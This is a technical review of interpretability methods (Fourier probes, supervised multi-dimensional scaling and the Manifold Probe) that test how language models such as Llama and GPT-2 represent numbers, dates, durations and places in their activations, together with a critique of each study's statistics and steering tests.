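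The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were at least close, for example with the intended digit changed but off by one. A similar intervention based on a straight line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. However, Levy and Geva had to multiply the reversed component by 19, which pushes activations far outside their ordinary range. They chose 19 because it was the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

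### A probe for every period

Levy and Geva compared number bases, but each probe still had a fixed period. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tried every whole-number period T from 1 to 150. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sums such as "8+5=", with both numbers between 1 and 199, and recorded the activation h at the last token. For each layer and period, they trained two affine probes:

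$$w_{\sin}\cdot h + b_{\sin} \approx \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

$$w_{\cos}\cdot h + b_{\cos} \approx \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

A Fourier probe predicts a sine and a cosine from activations, with the angle set by the label and a chosen period. For example, with a period of 10, the sum 8+5 = 13 is 1.3 turns, or 108 degrees after dropping the full turn. The targets are therefore 0.951 for the sine and −0.309 for the cosine. With a period of 7, they would be −0.782 and 0.623.

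Feucht and colleagues report reliably recovering sines and cosines with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These appear from about layer 15, when the model has moved the two numbers to the last token.

A good fit at period 10 does not show that 10 is special if 9 or 11 fits just as well, so the sweep tests those periods on the same activations. Each probe has 4,096 weights at every period, so extra flexibility cannot explain why some periods fit better than their neighbours.

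Feucht and colleagues do not mention held-out prompts when describing the probe training. If they used all 39,601 possible pairs, a probe fitted to pure noise could still reach an R squared of about 0.10 on its training data. But this could happen at every period, so overfitting alone would not produce peaks at the decimal periods.

They chart the R squared scores by layer and period but don't list the values. They describe the scores as significant at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and as strong but more diffuse at longer periods. This diffuseness is expected, because neighboring long periods give nearly identical waves. Between sums of 2 and 398, a wave of period 10 completes 39.6 cycles and a wave of period 11 completes 36, so they soon drift out of phase. Waves of periods 100 and 101 complete 3.96 and 3.92 cycles and stay almost the same, so activations that predict one will also predict the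 other.

The evidence for periods 50 and 100 is therefore weaker. Feucht and colleagues chose them partly because they scored well and partly, following Kantamneni and Tegmark, because they suit base 10. The sweep also skips fractional periods, including the 2.5 that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

At layer 18, the directions for the six periods were almost all perpendicular to one another, so the probes were not reading the same few directions under different names. The probes also traced similar waves on questions about hours, months and weekdays, on which they had no training. This partly makes up for the missing held-out test. (Patching experiments in the same study suggest that the model adds in base 10 before converting the total to a month or day.)

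### Reading the exact number

A probe that combines many waves can recover a whole number, which a single circle could not do in Levy and Geva's tests. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) applied such a probe to token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its input tokens before the first layer. They tested Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, all of which have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999.

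Since there is only one embedding per integer, an ordinary classifier has no example from which to learn an integer left out of its training. Kadlčík and colleagues avoided this problem by describing every integer n with a fixed list of sines and cosines, s(n). The probe gives each candidate n a score for an embedding x:

$$\text{score}(n, x) = \left(W_{\text{out}}\,s(n)\right)\cdot\left(W_{\text{in}}\,x\right)$$

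The two learned matrices convert the list and the embedding into vectors of 100 numbers, and the probe predicts the integer with the highest score. A formula supplies s(n), so the probe can score integers that were not in its training data.

They divided the integers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on other groups. Accuracy was close to perfect for almost every model. The probe scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings whose integers they had shuffled.

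The sinusoids also outperform a straight line, an exponential curve and a basis made of the number's binary digits. The binary comparison is slightly uneven, since ten binary digits are enough to write 999 and the list of sinusoids is probably much longer. Still, the result shows that the failure of one circle in Levy and Geva's work was a limit of that probe and does not mean that models lack the exact value.

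OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings had little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong basis.

Fu and colleagues used circular probes to compare two small transformers trained only on addition. The first added numbers of up to nine digits, which its tokenizer split into three-digit chunks. Each chunk of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000, once any carry is included, so this network had to learn remainders. The second added numbers up to 999, each a single token, and did not need to learn remainders. A circular probe recovered the last digit with 84% accuracy on test numbers from the first network's embeddings, but with 11% accuracy from the second's, about the same as guessing. The probes had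 the same form in both cases, so the probe alone cannot explain the circle in the first network.

They also trained linear classifiers to predict remainders from the number embeddings of eight existing language models. The table gives scores for four of these models, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Remainder after division by | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
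| 2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 34.3 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 7 | −9.4 | −7.1 | −10.2 | 84.4 |
| 9 | −6.9 | −2.9 | 10.5 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Probes can read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from every model. In DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest with 671 billion parameters, they can also read remainders for 3, 7 and 9. So language models are not generally limited to the short list of decimal periods found in Llama-3.1-8B, at least at the embedding.

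These classifiers are more flexible than circular probes. Ten classes can spread over as many as nine dimensions, whereas a circle uses two. For three classes the difference disappears, because three points always fit in a plane.

### Information that the model does not use

The birth-year probe fitted its data well by relying on a direction that had almost no variance and that the model did not use. A probe can also rely on an unused direction that carries a strong signal. Suppose a network stores a number n along two perpendicular directions, u and v, and every later layer reads only along u. A probe along v recovers n perfectly. Moving the activation along v changes the probe's output but not the network's answer, which we can't tell from the probe's score.

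A model may also carry information that is useful for some texts but not for the task at hand. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday addition questions and 10 of 144 month addition questions, about as many as guessing would get.

Remainders after division by 3 may be another example. They can be read almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B's number embeddings, but period 3 is not among the periods that Feucht and colleagues recovered at the end of a sum in Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model. The information seems to be present in the inputs but not carried into the total.

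A model may use information even when intervening on it has little effect. Levy and Geva could read more than 90% of numbers correctly from the activations, but could change a digit exactly only 10% to 15% of the time. They suggest that the model may have a second representation of the number, or may pass some of the information on before layer 3. Either would leave the model an intact copy to use.

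Fu and colleagues offer some evidence that readable remainders are associated with better arithmetic. They compared a network trained on ordinary text with one trained on the same text after every number had been replaced by a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. Both had the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but only the first had readable remainders. When they fine-tuned both on addition, the first learned much faster. However, the random numbers also removed everything else the second network could have learned about numbers from context, so the remainders may not be why the first network learned faster.

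## Comparing several candidate shapes by their distances

A circular probe can only test for circles, whatever its period. Tiblias and colleagues use supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) to compare circles with lines, half circles and separate clusters on the same activations. For each shape, the researcher specifies the distance between every pair of labels, then fits a linear projection of the activations to match those distances.

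Supervised multi-dimensional scaling takes its name from multi-dimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map. Given the distances between cities, it recovers their relative positions. Ordinary scaling takes the distances from the data, while the supervised version computes them from labels. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) describes an earlier method with the same name and the same two steps. Tiblias and colleagues use the idea to compare candidate shapes inside language models.

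### From distances to a projection

Let x be an activation, y its label, and d the distance that the hypothesized shape puts between two labels. SMDS looks for a matrix W that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2$$

Solving this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate it in two steps. They first build the ideal arrangement of points. If D is the table of squared distances between n inputs, they compute

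$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2} H D H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}, \qquad Y = V_m \Lambda_m^{1/2}$$

Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. V and Λ hold the m leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of B, and each row of Y is the ideal position of one input in m dimensions.

The second step is a ridge regression from the centred activations, X, to these positions:

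$$W = Y^{\top} X \left(X^{\top} X + \alpha I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

SMDS is therefore a decoding fit. With a circular distance, the ideal positions lie on a circle and SMDS becomes a circular probe. SMDS is new in that it can produce targets from any distance the researcher defines.

To score a shape, Tiblias and colleagues apply W to activations left out of the fit and compute the stress:

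$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W x_i - W x_j\rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A stress of 0 means that every projected distance is exactly right. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) points out that the usual form of this measure equals 1 when the projection puts every point in the same place, and that it has no upper limit.

If dates are scaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1, 2 April is at 0.25 and 2 July is at 0.5. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance from 1 January to 2 July is 2, and 2 April is 1.41 from each of them. Suppose that in the projection, the distance from 1 January to 2 July is 1.7, and 2 April is 1.2 from 1 January and 1.3 from 2 July. The squared errors add up to 0.149 and the squared ideal distances to 8, so the stress is about 0.019.

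### The seven candidates

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven distances. In the table, δ is the difference between two labels, λ is the difference between their logarithms, and M is the largest label. The last two columns show each distance applied to a pair of dates.

| Candidate | Distance | Arrangement | 1 Jan to 2 July | 1 Jan to 31 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | δ | straight line | 0.5 | 1 |
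| Logarithmic | λ | line with large values squeezed together | – | – |
| Semicircular | 2 sin(πδ/2) | half circle | 1.41 | 2 |
| Log-semicircular | 2 sin(πλ/2) | half circle with large values squeezed together | – | – |
| Circular | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | circle | 2 | 0 |
| Discrete circular | min(δ, M + 1 − δ) | steps round a closed loop | 182 | 1 |
| Cluster | 0 if the labels match, otherwise 1 | all labels equally far apart | 1 | 1 |

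The linear and circular candidates disagree most about the ends of the year. On the line, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as two dates can be. On the circle, they share a position. (The logarithmic rows are blank because 1 January has the label 0, which has no logarithm. The discrete circular row numbers the days from 0 to 364.)

Strictly, 31 December should be one day short of 1 January on the circle. Ignoring this gap makes almost no difference with 365 dates, but it matters when there are few labels. If the days of the week are scaled so that Monday is 0 and Sunday is 1, the circular formula puts Monday and Sunday on the same point. Numbering the days from 0 to 6 and dividing by seven instead of six avoids this.

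### Prompts about time

The five main datasets cover different kinds of time expression. Each prompt describes three people and asks a question whose answer is one of their names.

- **Date:** "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January." The question is who did so first.
- **Duration:** an activity starts on a given date and lasts between one day and four years. The question is whose ends first.
- **Notable events:** each person was born on the day of a historical event between 1900 and 2000. The question is who is oldest.
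- **Periodicity:** each person does something at a regular interval, from daily to every six years. The question is who does it most often.
- **Time of day:** each person does something at a given clock time, and the prompt states the current time. The question is who did it last.

The label is the date, duration or time belonging to the correct person. Tiblias and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and used at most 500 activations per search. They searched every layer at three positions: the last token of the time expression, the last token of the prompt and the answer token.

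The main experiments used the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Further tests used the base versions, which lack that training, and two larger Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### Which shapes won

The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, converted to stress from the negative logarithms that Tiblias and colleagues report. Lower is better.

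| Dataset | Best shape | Stress | Runner-up | Stress | Stress of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circular | 0.104 | discrete circular | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| Duration | logarithmic | 0.053 | log-semicircular | 0.096 | 0.155 |
| Notable events | semicircular | 0.137 | log-semicircular | 0.146 | 0.164 |
| Periodicity | logarithmic | 0.028 | log-semicircular | 0.133 | 0.164 |
| Time of day | circular | 0.298 | discrete circular | 0.320 | 0.487 |

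The logarithmic line won by the widest margins, and it came first for durations and periodicity in every model. The values in these datasets run from a day to several years. The first month takes up almost half of the distance to four years on a logarithmic line, but would take up only 2% on a straight line.

Tiblias and colleagues caution that the labels in their prompts are themselves logarithmically spaced, so the compression could be an artefact of the dataset. Testing durations spaced evenly in days would help settle this.

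The semicircle was the best fit for notable events in all five instruction-trained models. This agrees with earlier reports, including one by Engels and colleagues, that the years of the twentieth century form a U shape. It was not the best fit in the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, but those models answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which may have left too few usable activations.

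The circle fit the dates better than the other candidates in nearly every comparison, though often only slightly. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the discrete circle came first in cross-validation, but the ordinary circle came first in a larger resampling test, by 0.155 to 0.159.

SMDS also works with labels made of two numbers, such as the latitude and longitude of a city. Tiblias and colleagues used these labels to compare a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere fit best in all three main models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sphere's stress was 0.102, compared with 0.145 for the flat map.

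### How decisive is a win?

All the comparisons used three projected dimensions, the fewest that can hold every candidate shape when there are up to four clusters. Tiblias and colleagues then tested whether the best candidates were statistically better than the others.

They first used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the activations into ten parts and scores each part with a projection fitted to the other nine. They repeated this five times with different splits. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the shapes' rankings differed more than expected by chance, and a Nemenyi test to compare the shapes in pairs.

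On most datasets, this did not separate the top-ranked shape from those ranked second to fourth. For durations, periodicity and time of day, it did not separate the top-ranked shape from those ranked second and third.

To break the ties, they used bootstrapping. In each of 500 rounds, they drew a new sample from the activations with replacement, fitted every shape and scored it on the activations they had not drawn. This produced a statistically distinct winner for each of the five main datasets.

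The bootstrap shows that the ranking is stable when the same prompts are resampled, but it doesn't add new prompts. With 500 rounds, even a tiny difference can be significant if it is consistent. A date circle that wins by 0.004 wins reliably on these activations, but its lead is too small to be decisive.

Very different shapes can also have similar stress. Suppose the activations form a perfect flat circle with dates spread evenly over the year. The best linear projection onto a semicircle would have a stress of only about 0.13, even though it can't separate 1 January from 31 December. Most pairs of dates don't straddle the new year, so errors in the pairs that do add little to the stress. Comparing the errors for December and January dates would be a better test of whether the loop closes.

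In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the semicircle's stress on dates was 0.065, close to the circle's 0.057 and well below 0.13. The model's activations therefore probably contain both the circle and something that separates the two ends of the year.

### The candidates do not start level

To check that SMDS doesn't impose shapes on unstructured data, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and fitted each dataset's best shape again. Stress rose sharply in most cases, for example from about 0.03 to 0.59 for periodicity in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

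Time of day was the main exception. Shuffling the labels raised the circle's stress only from 0.30 to 0.37 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 0.35 to 0.38 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The circle fit this dataset better than the other shapes did, but only slightly better than a circle fitted to shuffled labels. Tiblias and colleagues report a clear circle at the token for the clock time but could not recover it at the end of the prompt. They suggest that the current time, which is also in the prompt, may interfere.

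The controls also show a bias toward circles over lines. With shuffled dates, the circle's stress was between 0.37 and 0.45 across the three main models, while the logarithmic line's was about 0.6 with shuffled durations. Part of the reason is that most distances on a circle are fairly similar. If a projection put every pair of points the same distance apart, the lowest possible stress would be 0.19 for a circle and 0.33 for a line. A circle can therefore get a lower stress than a line even when neither describes the activations well. Subtracting each shape's own shuffled score before ranking would make the comparison fairer.

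*"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (Smelser, Miller and Kobourov, 2024) shows that enlarging or shrinking a projection also changes its stress, even though its shape stays the same, and that at some scales a random arrangement scores best. SMDS limits the problem by giving its targets a fixed size, but regression tends to shrink its predictions when the data are noisy. A perfect circle shrunk to 68% of its proper size has a stress of about 0.10, roughly the score of the date circle in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. You can't tell from the score alone whether a circle is too small or has the right size but scattered points.

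The cluster shape cannot fit 365 dates in three dimensions, however the model represents them, because at most four points in three dimensions can all be equally far apart. The shape's stress on dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.63. Tiblias and colleagues found that the number of dimensions made little difference to the other shapes.

### When the question changes

Tiblias and colleagues also kept the sentences about people and dates but changed the question. One version asked who did something in a season such as spring, and another asked who did it in a cold or warm month. At the end of the prompt, the dates then formed clusters instead of a circle. Clock times formed similar clusters when the question asked who did something in the morning or evening.

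They conclude that models reshape the information to suit the task. This is plausible, but the labels changed along with the question. The season question had only four labels, one per season, so SMDS could not have found a circle of 365 dates even if one were still there. Fitting the dates under both questions would be a better test.

Clusters fit the seasons best in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a stress of 0.0011, compared with 0.0015 for a circle and 0.0018 for a straight line. This result is also less informative than the low stress suggests because, as with the seven weekday centroids, a linear map can move so few groups almost anywhere, so nearly every shape fits.

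The discrete circle did much worse, with a stress of 0.054, because no four points in Euclidean space can have the distances it specifies. Neighbouring seasons should be 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart, so spring and autumn must both lie exactly halfway between winter and summer. That puts them in the same place, when they should be 2 apart. Even a perfect fit to the closest arrangement SMDS can build has a stress of about 0.057 when the four groups are equal in size.

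The cold-or-warm question, which has two labels, is the most extreme case of the problem. Six of the seven shapes tied exactly in every model in the bootstrap. The seventh, the circle, put both labels at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for labels with two values.

### Adding noise to the fitted subspace

To test whether the model uses the directions SMDS finds, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise along them and measured how often the model still answered correctly. They did this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the first layer, on the last token of the time expression. The changed activation is

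$$x' = x + W^{+}\epsilon$$

where ε is a short list of random numbers and the pseudo-inverse of W converts it into a change in the activation.

The experiment covered dates, seasons and the question about parts of the day. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the noise was confined to two of the 3,072 dimensions. Noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in all 3,072 dimensions did more damage at low strengths.

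The question about parts of the day was the least affected. A time such as 19:37 spans several tokens, and the noise was applied only to the minutes, so the model could usually answer from the hour.

This is good evidence that the fitted directions contain something the model depends on, but the pseudo-inverse can stretch or shrink the noise, so the comparison with random subspaces is fair only if both kinds of noise move the activation equally far. The experiment also doesn't test the shape, because noise pushes the activation in every direction within the subspace and would disrupt a model that used a circle, a half circle or any other arrangement there.

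As a second piece of evidence, Tiblias and colleagues report a correlation of 0.51 between how well the best shape fits and how accurately the model answers, measured in the three instruction-trained Llama models, the only ones that performed above chance. Across the three main models, the correlation was −0.03.

The type of question may explain much of the positive result. The Llama models averaged 68% on the questions about seasons, temperature and parts of the day, compared with 43% on the five main datasets. Stress is also very low on those questions because they have only two or four labels. In the main date task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a better circle than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for the Llama model.

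### Shapes outside the list

SMDS can reject one shape in favour of another only if both are on the list of candidates. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the method tests hypotheses and does not discover new ones. If the true curve were a helix and the list contained only lines and circles, a line or a circle would still rank first.

The list of candidate shapes has grown since the original study. *Available shapes*, part of UKP Lab's software documentation, adds a spiral, a chain, a hierarchy and a Klein bottle, which is a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. UKP Lab's *Defining a Custom Shape* explains how to program a distance for any other shape. The researcher still has to think of the shape first, unlike in methods that learn the form of the curve from the activations.

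Even a correct shape describes only a projection, because SMDS, like any decoding fit, ignores the rest of the activation. Each candidate also gets its own W, so two shapes can both fit well because they describe different parts of the same activation. Tiblias and colleagues similarly suggest that close scores may mean a model keeps several valid representations at once. GPT-J's representations of numbers are a likely example. They lie close to a straight line in one direction and also carry waves of period 10, so SMDS could find both a good line and a good circle in the same activations, and ranking one above the other would hide that the model has both.

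## Letting the data choose the form of the curve

Modell introduced the Manifold Probe in May 2026. Unlike SMDS, it needs no list of candidate shapes. The researcher still supplies a label, such as a year, but the method learns which smooth functions of that label a linear projection can recover from the activations. These functions determine the curve. The method generalizes an older kind of probe that predicts the label's value.

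### Predicting the value itself

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected names of places with their coordinates, and names of people, artworks and headlines with their dates. They ran each name through Llama-2 and Pythia models, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and fitted a ridge regression from the activations A to the values Y:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

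Y holds either a time or a latitude and longitude. A linear map from Llama-2-7B's activations predicted the release dates of songs, films and books with an R squared of 0.788, and the coordinates of places in the United States with an R squared of 0.799, both on names left out of the fit. Llama-2-70B reached 0.885 and 0.864. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network made little difference, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly.

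A linear regression can predict the year well even when the years lie on a curve. Suppose the years 1950 to 2020 are spread evenly along a half circle. The best linear prediction of the year has an R squared of 0.99, because the coordinate along the diameter rises almost linearly with the year. The other coordinate, which peaks in 1985, adds nothing to the prediction, so the regression does not reveal the bend.

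Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that the geometry of their maps might come entirely from the labels. A model might have a separate on-off direction for each country and no map, and a probe could still produce a good map by multiplying each direction by the latitude of its country. To test this, they left whole countries, states or decades out of the fit. They scored each prediction by the share of other entities whose predictions landed closer to the true position, so random predictions would score 0.5 and lower is better. In Llama-2-7B, leaving out whole countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.170. Leaving out whole decades of releases raised it only from 0.147 to 0.158, so the probe could place works from decades left out of the fit.

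The probe placed the left-out countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe has to convert into human ones. They suggested that later work look for the model's coordinates directly.

Some of the score for places may also come from the names themselves. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning and should be compared with a floor (what simple inputs already predict) and a ceiling (what the full input can predict). An R squared of 0.8 for location would be much less impressive if the names alone gave 0.7 than if they gave 0.1. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one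 on geography, against a floor computed from the input text, and found that some of their claims hold but that the text largely explains others.

### Learning a function and a direction together

The Manifold Probe starts from an assumption about how the network builds an activation:

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi)$$

Here z is the label, φ(z) is its contribution to the activation, and η(ξ) is the contribution of everything else. As z varies, φ(z) traces the curve that the researcher wants to find. Modell assumes that the two contributions add and that the label is statistically independent of the other content.

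The curve can bend through several dimensions, so Modell writes it as a sum in which each function of the label multiplies a fixed direction:

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \cdots + u_d f_d(z)$$

For a half circle, two functions are enough, a cosine and a sine. The number helix has the same form, but Kantamneni and Tegmark chose its functions before fitting. The Manifold Probe searches for each function f together with a set of weights w that reads it from the activation:

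$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

A plain regression on the year fixes f(z) = z and fits only w and b. If f is also free, setting the function and the weights to zero gives a perfect but useless fit. Modell therefore requires each function to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each new function must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, because otherwise the search would keep returning the same function.

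Modell builds the functions of time from cubic B-splines, which are smooth bumps that each cover a small range of label values. A weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth curve. The pieces of the spline join at points called knots, and Modell uses four per year, or 280 for 70 years of release dates. With this much flexibility, the curve could easily fit noise, so the last term of the objective penalizes roughness, measured by the squared second derivative.

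The penalty is zero for a straight line and grows quickly as a wave's period gets shorter. Halving the period while keeping the variance the same multiplies the penalty by 16, so on integers, a wave of period 10 has 10,000 times the penalty of a wave of period 100. The weight of the penalty is chosen from the data separately for each function, so the method can still fit fast waves, but it favours slow trends, which makes it better suited to release dates than to last digits.

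After finding a function, the probe needs to place it in activation space. It does this with an encoding fit, which regresses the whole activation on the function. Because the function has mean 0 and variance 1, the solution is a simple average over the n inputs:

$$u_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_k(z_i)\,(x_i - \bar x)$$

The curve has to be drawn with u because u is the direction in which the average activation changes with the function. It generally differs from the weights w, which may depend heavily on directions with little variance, as in the birth-year probe, because this can help cancel out unrelated content.

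### Why the search is an eigenvalue problem

The problem of finding a function and a set of weights together has an exact solution when the penalties are fixed. The function is a weighted sum of known spline functions, f(z) = β · h(z), so finding it means finding the coefficients β. Let H be the matrix of centred spline values and X the matrix of centred activations, with one row per input.

For any given β, the targets Hβ are fixed, and the best weights w come from an ordinary ridge regression. Its predictions are AHβ, where

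$$A = X(X^\top X + \lambda_w I)^{-1}X^\top$$

Substituting the best w back into the objective removes w altogether. What remains is

$$\min_\beta\ \beta^\top M\beta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta^\top\Sigma\beta = 1$$

$$M = H^\top(I-A)H + \lambda_f S, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac{1}{n}H^\top H$$

The first part of M measures how badly the activations predict the function, and S expresses the roughness penalty as a matrix. The constraint is the requirement of unit variance. Minimizing one quadratic expression while holding another constant leads to the generalized eigenvalue problem

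$$M\beta = \nu\,\Sigma\beta$$

The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the function with the lowest penalized error. Each later eigenvector gives the best function uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If both penalties are zero, ν/n equals 1 − R² on the data used for fitting, so the eigenvalues rank the functions by how well the activations predict them.

Modell computes the solution by alternating between two regressions. The algorithm fits w to the current function, fits a smooth function of the year to the resulting predictions, rescales that function and repeats. This is equivalent to power iteration, a standard way of finding a leading eigenvector, so it reaches the best solution under mild conditions. Alternating also makes the penalties easy to adjust at each step.

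### Years and places in Llama-2-7B

Modell applied the probe to two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell fitted the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

The leading function of time was almost the year itself. At every layer, its test R squared was very close to that of a plain regression on the year. So for release dates, Gurnee and Tegmark's target was already close to the best single function, and the new information is in the functions after the leading one.

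For places, the leading function scored higher than either latitude or longitude. Three functions were much easier to predict than the rest, whereas a flat map would need only two. This suggests that the model's map of the United States is a curved sheet.

The individual functions are not unique, because any rotation of them describes the same curve. Modell used Varimax to find a rotation in which each function is close to zero for most labels and large for a few. After rotation, the top five functions of time at layer 16, halfway through the model, had test R squared values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34. Modell concludes that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are approximately linearly separated. Many of the top 32 functions of location were concentrated on individual states.

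Rotating the functions leaves their total R squared essentially unchanged, so the original five also average about 0.39. If the leading function scores about 0.79, as the year did for Gurnee and Tegmark, the other four average only about 0.29. The curve does bend, but individual activations follow the bends much less closely than they follow the year.

The decades are also far from cleanly separated. For example, a function might switch on for exactly one of seven equally common decades and have an R squared of 0.4. If the errors were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the average prediction for that decade and the average for the others would select about 88% of the works from that decade, but almost half of the selected works would come from other decades.

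The assumption of independence is hard to defend for these works. Gurnee and Tegmark note that songs, films and books are not spread evenly over time, and that the largest principal components separate the types of entity in each dataset. If films make up a larger share of the older works, the average that defines u will include some of the difference between films and songs. The creators' names cause a similar problem, because the activation for "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" also reflects whatever the model associates with Queen. The fitted curve therefore shows how the average activation changes with the year in this dataset, including the effects of anything else that changes with the year.

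Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator on the same side of the train-test split, so that a probe could not score well on the test set by learning when each creator was active. Modell describes a 50-50 split but does not mention this precaution.

The result for states raises the earlier concern about countries again. If the model had an on-off direction for each state, the true functions would have sharp edges at state borders. The roughness penalty would smooth these edges, so the probe could produce a smooth surface from separate state directions.

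### Steering by year

To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell fitted a three-function version at each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. The test used 1,400 works from the held-out half of the data, 200 from each decade. Each prompt named a work and left the model to complete its release year. The intervention changed the activation at the last token of the title:

$$x \leftarrow x + 100\,\hat\phi(z)$$

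Here z is the target year. With 70 target years and 32 layers, Modell ran 2,240 interventions per prompt. The score was the probability of an answer within two years of the target. For comparison, a model that spread its answers evenly from 1950 to 2020 would score about 7% for most targets.

Modell charts the scores but does not list them, and says the interventions had "some success". They worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and their success varied considerably with the target year. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. One likely reason is that the model has by then copied the relevant information to later tokens, as Mistral 7B does with weekdays. The interventions left the model about as likely to answer with a year as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

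This is evidence that the fitted directions affect the model's answer, but much weaker evidence for the shape of the curve. The formula leaves the work's original year in the activation and adds 100 times the fitted contribution of the target year. The result lies on a greatly enlarged copy of the curve, far from the model's own activations.

Modell also compares the steered runs with unsteered ones, but not with steering along a straight line. Gurnee and Tegmark had already changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for a famous song, film and book by fixing a single neuron in layer 19 at different values. The neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release date. Since adjusting one neuron can change the predicted decade, steering along a curve would have to work better than steering of comparable size along a straight line to show that the curve's bends matter.

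### A curve through every centroid

The Manifold Probe needs a lot of data. Modell estimates that the most advanced models might require tens of thousands of examples, and recommends using PCA first when there are fewer. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues had only 49 prompts, so they used a simpler method that draws a smooth curve through the seven centroids.

They first used PCA to reduce the activations to 64 coordinates, which loses nothing with only 49 points. They then averaged the activations by correct answer and gave each centroid an angle around the ring, calculated from its first two principal components:

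$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\mathrm{PC}_2, \mathrm{PC}_1)$$

The curve passes through the days in the order of these angles. The method doesn't use calendar order, so it is a finding that the days appear in that order. For letters of the alphabet and people's ages, Wurgaft and colleagues instead used the known order and drew an open curve.

The weekday curve is a periodic cubic spline. Between each pair of neighbouring centroids, every coordinate is a cubic polynomial in θ. Where two pieces meet, their values, slopes and second derivatives must agree, including where the last piece joins the first. The seven pieces have 28 coefficients per coordinate. Passing through the centroids at both ends of each piece imposes 14 conditions, and matching the slopes and second derivatives imposes another 14. Together, these conditions determine the curve completely.

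If seven centroids were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the spline through them would deviate from the circle by at most about 0.2% of its radius. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that steering along the weekday curve shifts the model's answer from one day to the next.

However, the spline would also pass exactly through seven randomly scattered centroids, as long as no two had the same angle. The residual error is zero either way, so the fit isn't evidence for or against a ring. One way to get an error would be to leave out a day, fit the curve to the other six and measure how far it passes from the missing centroid.

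The method also assumes that the ring lies in the plane of the top two principal components. This assumption roughly held for these activations but would have failed on Gupta and colleagues' clock-time prompts, where the first component tracked the hour.

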